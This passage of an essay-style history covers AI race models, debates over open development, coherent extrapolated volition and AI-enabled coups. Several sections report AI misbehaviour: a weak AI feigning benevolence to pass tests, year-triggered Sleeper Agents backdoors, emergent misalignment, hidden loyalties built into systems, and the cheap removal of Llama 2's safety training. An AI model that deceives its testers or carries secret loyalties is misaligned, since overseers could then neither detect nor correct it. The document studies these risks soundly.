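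Developing the technology could itself cause a disaster. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire. They did rough calculations and judged it extremely unlikely, and a more formal report in 1946, after the tests, reached the same conclusion. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that the episode does not show whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk to humanity, because the scientists never told them that the risk was serious. With AI the risk might be much larger. An accident would harm everybody, while the winner of the race would get most of the benefit, so each state has too little reason to be careful.

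Some of the fastest ways to develop AI are also among the hardest to supervise. With more computing power, AIs can think faster or run in more copies than human overseers can follow. The states most willing to use such methods would be those that thought the danger was smallest or cared least about it. Shulman and Armstrong thought these states would therefore be more likely to take the lead, in which case the average government's caution would offer little reassurance.

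Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to reach. Ordinary progress in AI brings large benefits, which few governments would give up to prevent a distant danger. Inspectors can look for rare materials and large specialised plants in a nuclear programme, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Other states can punish a country after it builds a bomb, but a country that secretly sets off an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish. They saw one way around these obstacles: if early AI gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use it to enforce safety rules and take the next steps slowly. This resembles Goertzel's AI Nanny, except that the winners of a race would be in charge.

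### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned these worries into a small mathematical model. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

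A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one is 0.2 ahead. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s* and the enmity between the teams is *e*, the follower can get at most about *s* − 0.2 by winning, and it gets *s*(1 − *e*) by letting the leader win. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = 0.2/*e*. At that level the follower no longer gains by cutting its precautions, so the leader doesn't need to cut its own any further. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

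With a lead of 0.2, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 lowers the safety level from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. In both cases the leader wins and the follower never builds anything, but the leader still drops most of its precautions because the follower might build first.

This rule applies only when every team knows every other team's capability. If nobody knows even their own, each team has to choose the same safety level. Lowering it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But it also makes the team less safe in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take larger risks to compensate.

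The formulas for the three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A larger μ makes the outcome safer, because skill then matters more in deciding the race and cutting corners matters less. Lower enmity also makes it safer, while extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Ignorance is always the safest case, because a team has more reason to gamble if it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Which kind of knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other parameters. With high enmity it is usually worse if every team knows everything, but in the third row of the table it is worse if each team knows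 only its own strength.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the case of complete ignorance, because researchers knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard AI was or which methods would lead to it. Companies now advertise test results for each new model, which moves them towards the case where everyone knows each team's capabilities, although they can still keep their strongest systems private. Based on their model of the race, Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams, building trust, agreeing on common aims and preferring research in which recklessness gives little advantage. They also thought keeping capabilities secret might sometimes help, but warned in a footnote that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

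The model supports part of each side's case in the 2008 debate. Hanson wanted people to stop describing a rival's success as a catastrophe, which is what high enmity means in the model. Two teams with an exaggerated fear of each other will skip precautions even if nobody could ever have used AI to take over, so Hanson's warning on this point also holds on the smooth landscape. Yudkowsky, in the model's terms, was trying to lower *e*. He told Hanson that he had gone to "tremendous lengths" to reduce conflict over which AI to build. He wanted an AI that served humanity's considered wishes instead of one faction's politics, so that altruistic projects could cooperate more easily.

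The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a controllable AI may also be easier for a company to sell. It assumes that every team judges the danger correctly, which leaves out the overconfident states that worried Shulman and Armstrong. It also treats the race as a single contest that settles everything, which Hanson doubted.

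### The trouble with looking

Inspectors who check a treaty also tell each side how strong the other is. If the treaty holds, this does no harm, because the parties have agreed not to race. Judging by the model, inspection could make matters worse if the treaty is weak, because two governments that had each assumed a comfortable lead might discover that they were almost level.

An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, describes a related problem with an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run above a certain size. Each extra check that reassures one side may also expose the other's secrets. If inspectors look less closely, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use them to demand more inspection. Better AI tools would help inspectors catch cheating, but would also help them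 work out secrets from what they were allowed to see. Plan A's chip counts avoid some of this problem, because an inspector can count chips without learning what the programs on them do. The problem remains for its ceiling on capabilities, because somebody has to examine the AIs themselves.

Specialists still disagree about how serious the problem is. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues that it makes enforcement fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on MIRI's research, is more hopeful. It proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict research. States could punish violators with sanctions or by destroying their infrastructure. The speaker cites past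 arms control agreements as precedents, but admits that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

The race that Miller expected has begun, but with AI instead of ems. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In June 2026, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement.

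### Yudkowsky's open-source plan

Even if no treaty can restrain the competitors, they still have to decide what to tell one another. Yudkowsky at first favoured open development. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999; revised 2000) proposed that volunteers around the world help write the core of an AI, as they had written the Linux operating system. He wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnological weapons might otherwise destroy humanity first. He believed that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He expected volunteers to test the code and contribute ideas, and each good idea to attract more volunteers.

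He also wanted to create an industry around the early AI, which would help programmers write and debug ordinary software. Companies would make money from it and develop new parts for it. To stop any of them from blocking the project with patents, he suggested a licence that would let the project use any patented invention that depended on its code. The institute he hoped to found would later use all this work to build the self-improving AI.

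Yudkowsky was open with programmers but not especially keen to consult anyone else, so his approach would have spread the technology widely without giving the public a say in it. He wrote that the easiest path to the Singularity would be for politicians not to interfere and television to ignore the subject, though he doubted this was possible. He thought his supporters should resist or evade AI regulation. If a government made the work too difficult, he wanted the project to move to Australia or even China, and in the worst case he wanted its members to go underground and submit their code anonymously.

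He worried a lot about companies splitting the project into incompatible versions. When he argued for open source, he did not discuss the chance that a reckless group would use the code to build a dangerous AI. He still thought a machine might discover the right morality for itself, in which case it would matter much less who finished first.

In a note he later added to the plan, in a copy last modified in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that much of the plan had become obsolete since the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. The institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. A private research team would design the AI in three stages. He attributed the change mainly to a better understanding of self-improving AI, which might need fewer resources than he had thought. He did not say that publishing the code would be dangerous. He wrote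 that the old plan would remain a valid fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

The problem did prove harder, but by then he had other reasons for secrecy. He had come to believe that most AI designs would be lethal, and that help from thousands of strangers could produce one sooner. In 2018 the institute, which had been renamed MIRI, announced that it would keep most of its new research unpublished by default.

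### Hibbard and Goertzel on building in the open

Hibbard, who had spent much of his career on free scientific software, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Open Source AI*, a paper for a 2008 conference on general AI, he argued that an open design would discourage corruption, let many people look for errors and make political cooperation easier. This followed from his fear of rich owners, because outsiders can object to a machine's purpose only if they know what that purpose is.

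Published code would help them only up to a point. Someone without one of the enormously expensive computers Hibbard expected could read the design but not run it, and a rich owner could copy the design and change the goals. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the company was running the program it had published. Openness would therefore make Hibbard's regulator more effective but could not replace it.

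Goertzel defended open development for a more scientific reason. In an October 2010 blog post, he used the name "Scary Idea" for the Singularity Institute's belief that anyone who built advanced AI without a special theory of how to make it friendly would very probably destroy humanity. He accepted that this could happen but had never seen a convincing argument that it was likely. He thought nobody could develop a good theory of an AI's ethics without AIs to study, so researchers should build simple ones, observe how they behaved and improve the theory as they went. He and Joel Pitt later wrote *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), in which they gave up on guaranteeing friendliness and looked for ways to make it more likely. They wanted advanced AI sooner rather than later, and they wanted the early stages of its self-improvement to be slow, with people closely involved.

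Goertzel's method depends on early machines behaving much as later ones will. Shulman and Armstrong had given a reason to doubt this. An AI can pursue almost any goal better with resources and protection from attack, so a weak AI may gain by seeming benevolent. Testers could then collect years of reassuring results and learn little about what it would do once it was strong. Even so, experiments might catch many other faults, and an untested theory could fail too. A slow takeoff would help Goertzel's method because researchers could study many intermediate machines, while a jump within days would leave them no time to learn from the last one they could still control.

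His advice to publish is also in tension with his wish for slow self-improvement. An open project can choose to proceed slowly, but it cannot make everyone who has copied its code do the same.

### OpenAI and the case for many AIs

In December 2015, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that planned to publish its research and share any patents. They wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and to be distributed as widely as was safe, partly because they feared that one company's founder might gain control of it. In an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that month, Altman said that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and he thought that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional harmful one. He considered this safer than a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

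This argument for a distributed order, like den Otter's plan, fails if attack is much easier than defence, because each additional owner then makes a disaster more likely. If each of 1,000 owners independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of using the technology to cause an unstoppable catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 per cent.

The blogger Scott Alexander made another objection within days. He argued that publishing everything would help the careless most if the takeoff were fast and a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, made a similar argument in a January 2016 e-mail to Musk and Altman, which OpenAI released in 2024. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. To him, "open" meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, and the laboratory did not have to share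 the science. Musk agreed. Less than a month after the launch, the founders were treating openness as a policy for the early years, although the public announcement had not presented it that way.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, which have different effects. He expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term. In the longer term, he favoured openness about safety techniques and goals, but worried that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could bring competitors closer together just as advanced AI arrived. If a safety method takes six months to apply, a laboratory with a year's lead can use it and still win, but one with a two-month lead would have to skip it to stay ahead.

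The model he had built with Armstrong and Shulman gives the same result. If sharing code cuts a leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.1, its safety level falls by half. Within the model, only halving enmity as well would make up for this. Sharing might reduce enmity, since people who work together on common code may trust each other more, but nobody has shown that it does so by that much. Publishing a safety technique is different because, if the technique makes precautions easier for everyone, each team can be safer without falling behind.

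Bostrom's answer also depended on whom one wanted to benefit. Faster progress could save many people alive now who would otherwise die of diseases that AI might cure. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would care much more about slightly reducing the risk of existential catastrophe.

### What happened to openness

OpenAI gradually became less open about its research. In its charter of April 2018, it said it expected concerns about safety and security to reduce what it published. It also promised that if another careful project with good aims came close to building general AI first, it would stop competing and help that project, much as Armstrong and colleagues had advised rivals to merge. In February 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, for fear of misuse. It released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence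 of misuse. By March 2023 its report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, design or training data, and the company cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told *The Verge* that sharing the research had been a mistake.

An outsider cannot tell how much each reason counted, because a company would stop publishing whether it wanted to protect its profits or to keep a dangerous method from careless rivals. Hibbard would have wanted an independent body to inspect the company in either case. The safety argument for secrecy is strongest for a laboratory that uses its lead to be careful. One that keeps its methods secret but rushes out its products gives up the public benefits of openness without gaining any extra time for safety work.

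Other companies did the opposite and released "open-weight" models. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model or train it further. This is less openness than Hibbard and Goertzel wanted, because most companies that release weights don't release the training data.

Open-weight models have shown how briefly secrecy can protect a lead. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before it answers, and hid the raw reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well on tests of mathematics and programming, and a paper on how it had trained the model. OpenAI's main advantage in this kind of model had lasted about four months. This was good evidence for Hanson's view of copying, although a four-month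 lead would matter much more in a fast takeoff.

They have also shown that a developer cannot enforce its safety rules on a model after giving it away. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had released that year. A company that runs a closed model can correct it, watch for misuse or switch it off, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A mistaken release is therefore permanent, while a company that wrongly withholds weights can still release them later.

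Open weights spread some power. A hospital or a small country can run a good model without permission from an American company, and independent researchers can study how it works. But a person who can run one copy has far less power than a company that can run millions of copies of the same model. Altman's many good AIs could resist the bad ones only if their owners had enough computers.

The current arrangement also looks much like the last possibility on Yudkowsky's list of landscapes. The leading closed laboratories can read everything open developers publish and study every model they release, while keeping their own best methods private. Open developers can narrow the gap by copying what they see in released products, but they cannot copy a system that a laboratory uses only for its own research.

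## Whose aims would a dominant system serve?

If one of the leading laboratories used a private lead to gain control of the world, everyone else would have to live with the aims that the laboratory had given its system. Yudkowsky's critics raised this worry from the start. They distrusted the Sysop, the machine guardian he proposed in 2000, and many also distrusted whoever would build it.

### Theocracy and Lord Acton

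On 14 March 2000, sayke told Yudkowsky that a theocracy "might sound nifty" but would be neither stable nor feasible. Sayke did not see how people could judge whether an all-knowing machine would become corrupt, and doubted that it made sense to call a plan clever or dumb once people had given up personal control. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has personal control anyway, because people do not control their quarks, neurons or surroundings, and no tool works every time. He argued that keeping control just means using the tool most likely to work.

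This answer overlooks that people can stop using an ordinary tool, such as a hammer, or replace it if it breaks, but could do neither with a Sysop that went wrong. Yudkowsky also wrote that regarding the Sysop as an agent rather than a powerful tool was an "essentially subjective" choice. Yet in the same message he refused to trust sayke with the job because sayke was an agent rather than a tool. A subjective distinction cannot justify trusting the Sysop but not sayke.

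A similar argument arose in November 2008 in the comments on Yudkowsky's defence of singletons. A reader named Chris cited Lord Acton, the nineteenth-century historian who wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Chris thought a single ruler would be corrupted, while a group of rulers would fight over control. He added that democracies can also be rushed into disaster, and he saw no reason to expect whoever wrote the first constitution to refuse a crown as George Washington had. He preferred a world of contending powers, even with many casualties, because if a tyrant captured a singleton, there would be little hope of freedom ever returning.

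Yudkowsky answered that Acton's rule, that power corrupts, was about humans, and that keeping human corruption out of a machine was the easy part. But he said it was not simple to trust the people who set the machine up, or to work out how to specify a Friendly AI's aims and build it. Disputants often failed to separate these three problems.

His argument about the machine is a good one for minds that people design from scratch, which need not share a chieftain's love of rank. It is weaker for language models, which learn from human writing. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued that AIs should enslave humans. A machine can also seek power without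 being corrupt, because power helps with almost any goal. Its safety therefore depends mainly on its aims and on the people who choose them.

### How coherent extrapolated volition would work

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) so that the builders of a dominant system would not have to choose its aims themselves. He explained it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that it is in box B. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

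A machine that followed CEV would do this for the whole of humanity:

1. It models the mind of every living person in as much detail as it needs.
2. It predicts what each person would want with more knowledge and more time or ability to think.
3. It takes account of who they wish they were. Fred now wants to kill Steve, and says that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The machine concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.
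4. It predicts how people would influence one another if they had longer to grow up together.
5. It looks for wishes on which the results agree, and acts on those.
6. It asks what procedure humanity would want in its place. The answer might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, a legislature or no machine at all.

Yudkowsky defined three measures of how much to trust a prediction of a person's future wish. "Spread" is how unpredictable the wish is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today.

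Where people's wishes conflict, the machine would consider how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people share it. A weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but if influence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their preference, the minority would have to care more than six times as much to prevail. Somebody would still have to decide how to compare the strength of one person's wish with another's.

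He wanted the machine to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose that people's wisest future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecake, but not filling their lives with it. If the predictions became too chaotic, the machine would leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

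Two days after settling on these rules, Yudkowsky decided that perhaps the machine should not start with them. He thought a sufficiently strong agreement should be able to rewrite the whole procedure, because people can hardly ever remove a requirement to compromise by compromising. He added that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

### No bill of rights

Several libertarians asked why the machine should combine everyone's wishes instead of giving each person power over their own life. Yudkowsky answered that a collective procedure could be turned into an individual one, but not the reverse. If the programmers started with individual wishes, the rules for how those wishes interact would be permanent, and the programmers would have to get them right the first time. They would also have to decide who counts as an individual. For instance, a machine that followed an infant's wishes might never let the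 child grow into an ordinary adult, because a six-month-old does not want that.

He refused to include a list of rights for the same reason. If he chose ten, he expected to get at least three wrong, and he thought imposing them would amount to taking over the world. He accepted that if only 20 per cent of people turned out to be kind after the extrapolation, the other 80 per cent might let anyone with computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm any of the voters.

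In 2008 Yudkowsky cited almost the same cruelty as a reason the world needs a singleton. A singleton guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have the power to stop that cruelty, but CEV would not guarantee that it did. His case for a singleton therefore also depends on the hope that most people, once wiser, would want to protect minds that cannot vote.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's safeguard was a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could refuse to run the machine, but they could not adjust the result until they liked it. He allowed them perhaps three attempts with different starting procedures. He thought even a good future would be hard to judge because it would contain things that horrify people today, just as interracial marriage might appall an American from 1800 who saw the year 2000.

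Yudkowsky denied that this was theocracy. In June 2004 he told the SL4 list that if a Friendly AI worked, setting it in motion would be humanity's extrapolated decision taking effect. The collective volition was not something outside the AI that it would try to satisfy. Yet he also thought the AI should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might start consulting it instead of thinking for themselves. Anyone who suspected that it had misread humanity would have no reasoning to check and would have to trust the builders and the judge.

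### Why rivals might agree

Yudkowsky hoped that such an abstract goal would give rival projects less to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who could control a superintelligence and were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They would ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore an instruction to obey the Qur'an, so they would need advice general enough for him to accept, and the best argument for it would be that he would want them to follow it too. They would tell him to rely on a wiser version of himself and to include everyone in the world, since he would never agree to include only Muslims. They would then have to take this advice themselves.

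The argument resembles asking two children to agree on how to divide a cake before they know who will choose first. It would not persuade a person who simply wants to own the world, whom Yudkowsky called Dennis, or a project team too careless to doubt itself. Yudkowsky excluded both from the argument, and admitted that he did not know whether the remaining projects would still have something to fight about.

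Even careful rivals might agree on a project only because each expects to be proved right. The al-Qaeda programmers assume that a wiser humanity would turn to Islam, and Yudkowsky assumes that it would not. A Last Judge, who previews the result to protect humanity from a bad one, could break the agreement by telling one side that it has lost, and that side might then go back to building its own machine. Yudkowsky saw this danger and wanted the terrorists to set up many safeguards around their judge, in case they learned that everyone would become an atheist and were tempted to interfere.

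### Wishes that do not agree

In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case CEV should fail rather than force an answer. He had some hope of coherence because many disputes depend on factual mistakes or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatreds cancel out, because each side in a feud hates the other, while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who love everyone, add up. But people who wish everyone well can still disagree about what is good for people, as they do about religion or the moral status of animals.

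Extrapolated humans may therefore agree on little. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example that nearly all of them might want not to be turned into paperclips. A machine that acted only on such agreement would prevent a few catastrophes and leave people to settle everything else, much as the Sysop would have done. Arbital also presents CEV as a goal only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated aims, so builders would have to solve the problem of specifying aims before they could use CEV. Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2004, when he wrote that a designer's intentions would make no difference to the outcome without a technical solution to Friendly AI.

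Goertzel proposed a more modest method in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). He disliked the idea of a machine that told people what they really wanted. To show why, he rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie because she is clever and sexy. The machine discovers that she reminds him of his mother, predicts that he would be disgusted if he understood this, and decides that he does not want to marry her. Goertzel thought Fred should be allowed to find this out for himself, because outgrowing illusions is part of being human. He also doubted that there is a single future Fred to consult, since small accidents could turn him into any of many different people.

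Goertzel's machine would start from the goals people have now. He called a person's goals and beliefs together a "gobs", and defined a distance between any two of them. The machine then searches for one set that does well on four criteria:

- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact;
- it is close, on average, to the sets that people actually hold;
- evidence supports its beliefs.

The result depends heavily on how the programmers define "close, on average". Suppose three people want to spend 0, 0 and 90 per cent of a budget on space travel. Minimising the total distance from their wishes gives 0, as a majority vote would. Minimising the sum of the squared distances gives 30. Minimising the largest distance, so that nobody is too unhappy, gives 45. Goertzel acknowledged that different groups would argue for different settings, and suspected that CEV would have the same problem if anyone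 defined it equally precisely.

He had a technical reason to prefer a direct search. In experiments with a reasoning program, he had repaired inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The program sometimes ended up very far from the beliefs it started with, even though a consistent set was close to them. He thought CEV might drift in the same way.

Goertzel conceded that his method would probably preserve more of humanity's bad qualities. In the United States in 1800, its criterion of closeness to existing opinion would have counted in favour of slavery. He expected the machine to change as people did, but a powerful machine that acts on present opinion may also slow changes in people's views. CEV might have rejected slavery at once, but only by overruling what most people said they wanted.

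Unlike CEV as Yudkowsky described it, *Coherent Aggregated Volition* does not need a singleton. Goertzel wrote that builders could use it for one dominant AI or for many roughly equal ones, perhaps each with different settings. He also thought they could test it immediately on simple programs. In 2012 he renamed it Coherent Blended Volition. According to LessWrong's entry of that name, he worried that readers confused aggregation with averaging, when he wanted a creative blend of different values. But a blend is harder to define than an average, so he gave up some of the precision that had distinguished his idea from CEV.

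Neither method gives a builder a reason to use it. A reader of Goertzel's post asked how likely it was that a benevolent government that valued all its citizens equally would build the first superintelligence.

### What to do with unlimited power

In *Not Taking Over the World*, a December 2008 post reprinted in his and Hanson's book, Yudkowsky put this question to Hanson. He complained that Hanson had accused him of wanting to take over the world. But he admitted that if an AI could improve itself extremely fast and its builders could choose its goals, it would take "some work" to find a way to avoid taking over the world.

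Yudkowsky asked Hanson to suppose that somebody had handed him unlimited power. Doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave the sick to die. The owner of such power could no longer claim that he had to crush his enemies or spy on people for his own safety. If someone did nothing because he did not trust himself, Yudkowsky would reluctantly agree that he had done right, though he thought better choices existed. Yudkowsky saw his own error as the main danger, since almost every idea he had about such forces would be wrong, and he did not picture himself as the hero of a battle against evil.

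Hanson replied by imagining a ring of power on a pedestal with a dozen people around it. He would take the ring if they could not make a deal and he thought he would use it better than whoever was about to grab it. He accepted that the others might regard this as an act of war and kill him first. Everyone around the pedestal could sincerely reason the same way, and together they would start the fight each wanted to avoid. Yudkowsky objected that he had asked what Hanson would do with the ring, not whether he would take it. Another reader, Billy Brown, doubted that any answer could satisfy everyone. He argued that an owner who gave all individuals what they wanted would destroy traditions and communities that others value, and they would curse him for it.

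In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky rejected the idea that he was building a god to rule over everyone and said he was not entitled to program in his own vision of the future. As far as anyone can tell, he was sincere, but outsiders had only his word for it. Years earlier, in his *SIAI critique*, Hibbard had complained that movements which claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people cause misery whenever they gain power.

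### The founders of OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep any one person from controlling advanced AI. By the summer of 2017 they needed much more money for computers and were negotiating over a new company that could raise it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly. He wanted a board of about twelve people, or perhaps sixteen if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world.

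On 20 September Ilya Sutskever e-mailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. The e-mail became public in November 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He said that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's laboratory DeepMind, might create one. He therefore thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but Sutskever wrote that the negotiations had shown that absolute control was very important to Musk. Sutskever also asked Altman why he wanted so much to be chief executive and how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough, and the plan for the company collapsed.

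These e-mails are good evidence that people who start a laboratory to prevent a dictatorship can soon suspect one another of wanting to be dictators. But they are not evidence that Musk or Altman would have become one, since the founders were arguing over ownership and both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publish the messages that helped them.

One possible restraint on a system's builders is that the people they depend on can leave. Musk had told the others that this was their greatest power. Sutskever disagreed, because once the company was on its way to AGI, it would matter more than any individual. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The threat was still powerful enough to override the board's legal authority.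 It restored a leader, but employees could also use it against one. It would be much weaker at a company whose AIs could do the employees' work.

### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) developed this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They point out that anyone trying to seize a country has always needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991, for example, hardliners in Moscow failed to seize power partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

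Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AIs that are loyal to him and obey unlawful orders. The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that other people use, including military robots that pass every test and later turn on their owners. If AIs design their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people could keep the AIs that are best at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to themselves, and use them to gain power until nobody could stop them.

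Yudkowsky had offered a machine without human weaknesses as the answer to Acton's warning that power corrupts. In these coup scenarios, the machine's reliability is the danger, because soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to take part, out of conscience or fear of prison, and a perfectly obedient robot has neither. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would not help if the builder were dishonest, because he could keep almost the whole design and have the machine consult only his own wishes instead of all of humanity's.

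Outsiders would have to inspect the system to find such a change. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the largest models. In 2025 Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only question the model, not examine its internal workings or training data. Inspectors can therefore find some hidden aims, but they may need the kind of access companies are least willing to give. The hidden aim in this test was also much simpler than a plot by a capable AI to help its maker.

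Davidson and colleagues recommend such audits, along with strong security against tampering. They want companies to train AIs to refuse to help with a coup, even when the head of the company orders it, and to let several independent groups use the most powerful systems. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the companies, and buy AI for the army and other vital services from more than one supplier. A secretly disloyal system would then control only part of the army, but that may still be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have sometimes carried one out while other forces hesitated.

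These safeguards keep humans and their institutions in charge, as Hughes had wanted, without anyone having to work out what humanity would wish for if it were wiser. But someone still has to define a coup. An AI that refuses every unlawful order gives little protection against a government that changes the law first. If the AI instead judges for itself whether a law is legitimate, it has some of the power that sayke and Chris did not want to give a machine.

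## Which should come first: self-improving AI, brain emulation or tools?

The difficulty of giving a machine good aims depends partly on the kind of machine. Yudkowsky assumed that somebody would have to specify a self-improving AI's aims from scratch. A brain emulation would start with the aims of the person it copied, and a program that only answered questions might not need aims of its own. Some early researchers therefore asked whether people should try to change the order in which these technologies arrived.

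Which technology came first also mattered to the dispute over whether one system would dominate. A self-improving AI that came first and outpaced everyone would probably create a singleton. Brain emulations would begin as many separate people, and tools would leave decisions to their users, so both seemed more likely to lead to a distributed order. Shulman argued that emulations could also lead to a singleton.

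### An economy of copies

In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) started from the possibility that designing an AI is one of the hardest tasks people face. Computers might then match the brain's power long before anyone could program them to think. Hanson compared emulation to moving old software to a new type of computer, which programmers can do without understanding the software if they know the language it was written in. Emulating a brain would require good models of individual cells and a map of how the cells connect.

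An em starts with an adult's education, so making another worker takes only as long as building the hardware. Hanson's example was a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. A lender offers to pay for a copy's computer, and she agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still find life worth living. Each copy can make the same choice, so twenty doublings turn one lawyer into more than a million. Pay for contract law then falls to nearly the lowest wage any capable em will accept. Most ems might refuse to copy themselves on those terms, but a few willing ones could fill the profession.

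Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who, unusually, would work for very little and valued life even when it was hard. The most successful ems would also have to be relaxed about death. An em that ran out of money would lose its computer, and Hanson expected selection to favour ems that thought this not much worse than being too drunk to remember a party. In the long run, the families of copies that earned the best return on their investments would dominate, and they would give up any pleasure that did not make them more productive.

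Hanson still thought that almost everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise even as wages fell. How a person fared would depend on what she owned. Suppose a woman gets 90 per cent of her income from work and 10 per cent from investments, and her wages fall to a twentieth of their former level. To make up the loss, her investment income must grow to about nine and a half times its original level. If it doubled every month, as Hanson later thought the whole economy might, this would take just over three months. Someone with no investments would never recover. Hanson advised readers to diversify their savings and look for ways to sell part of their future wages. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax ems and compensate the losers rather than ban ems, since a ban in one country would only leave another to develop them.

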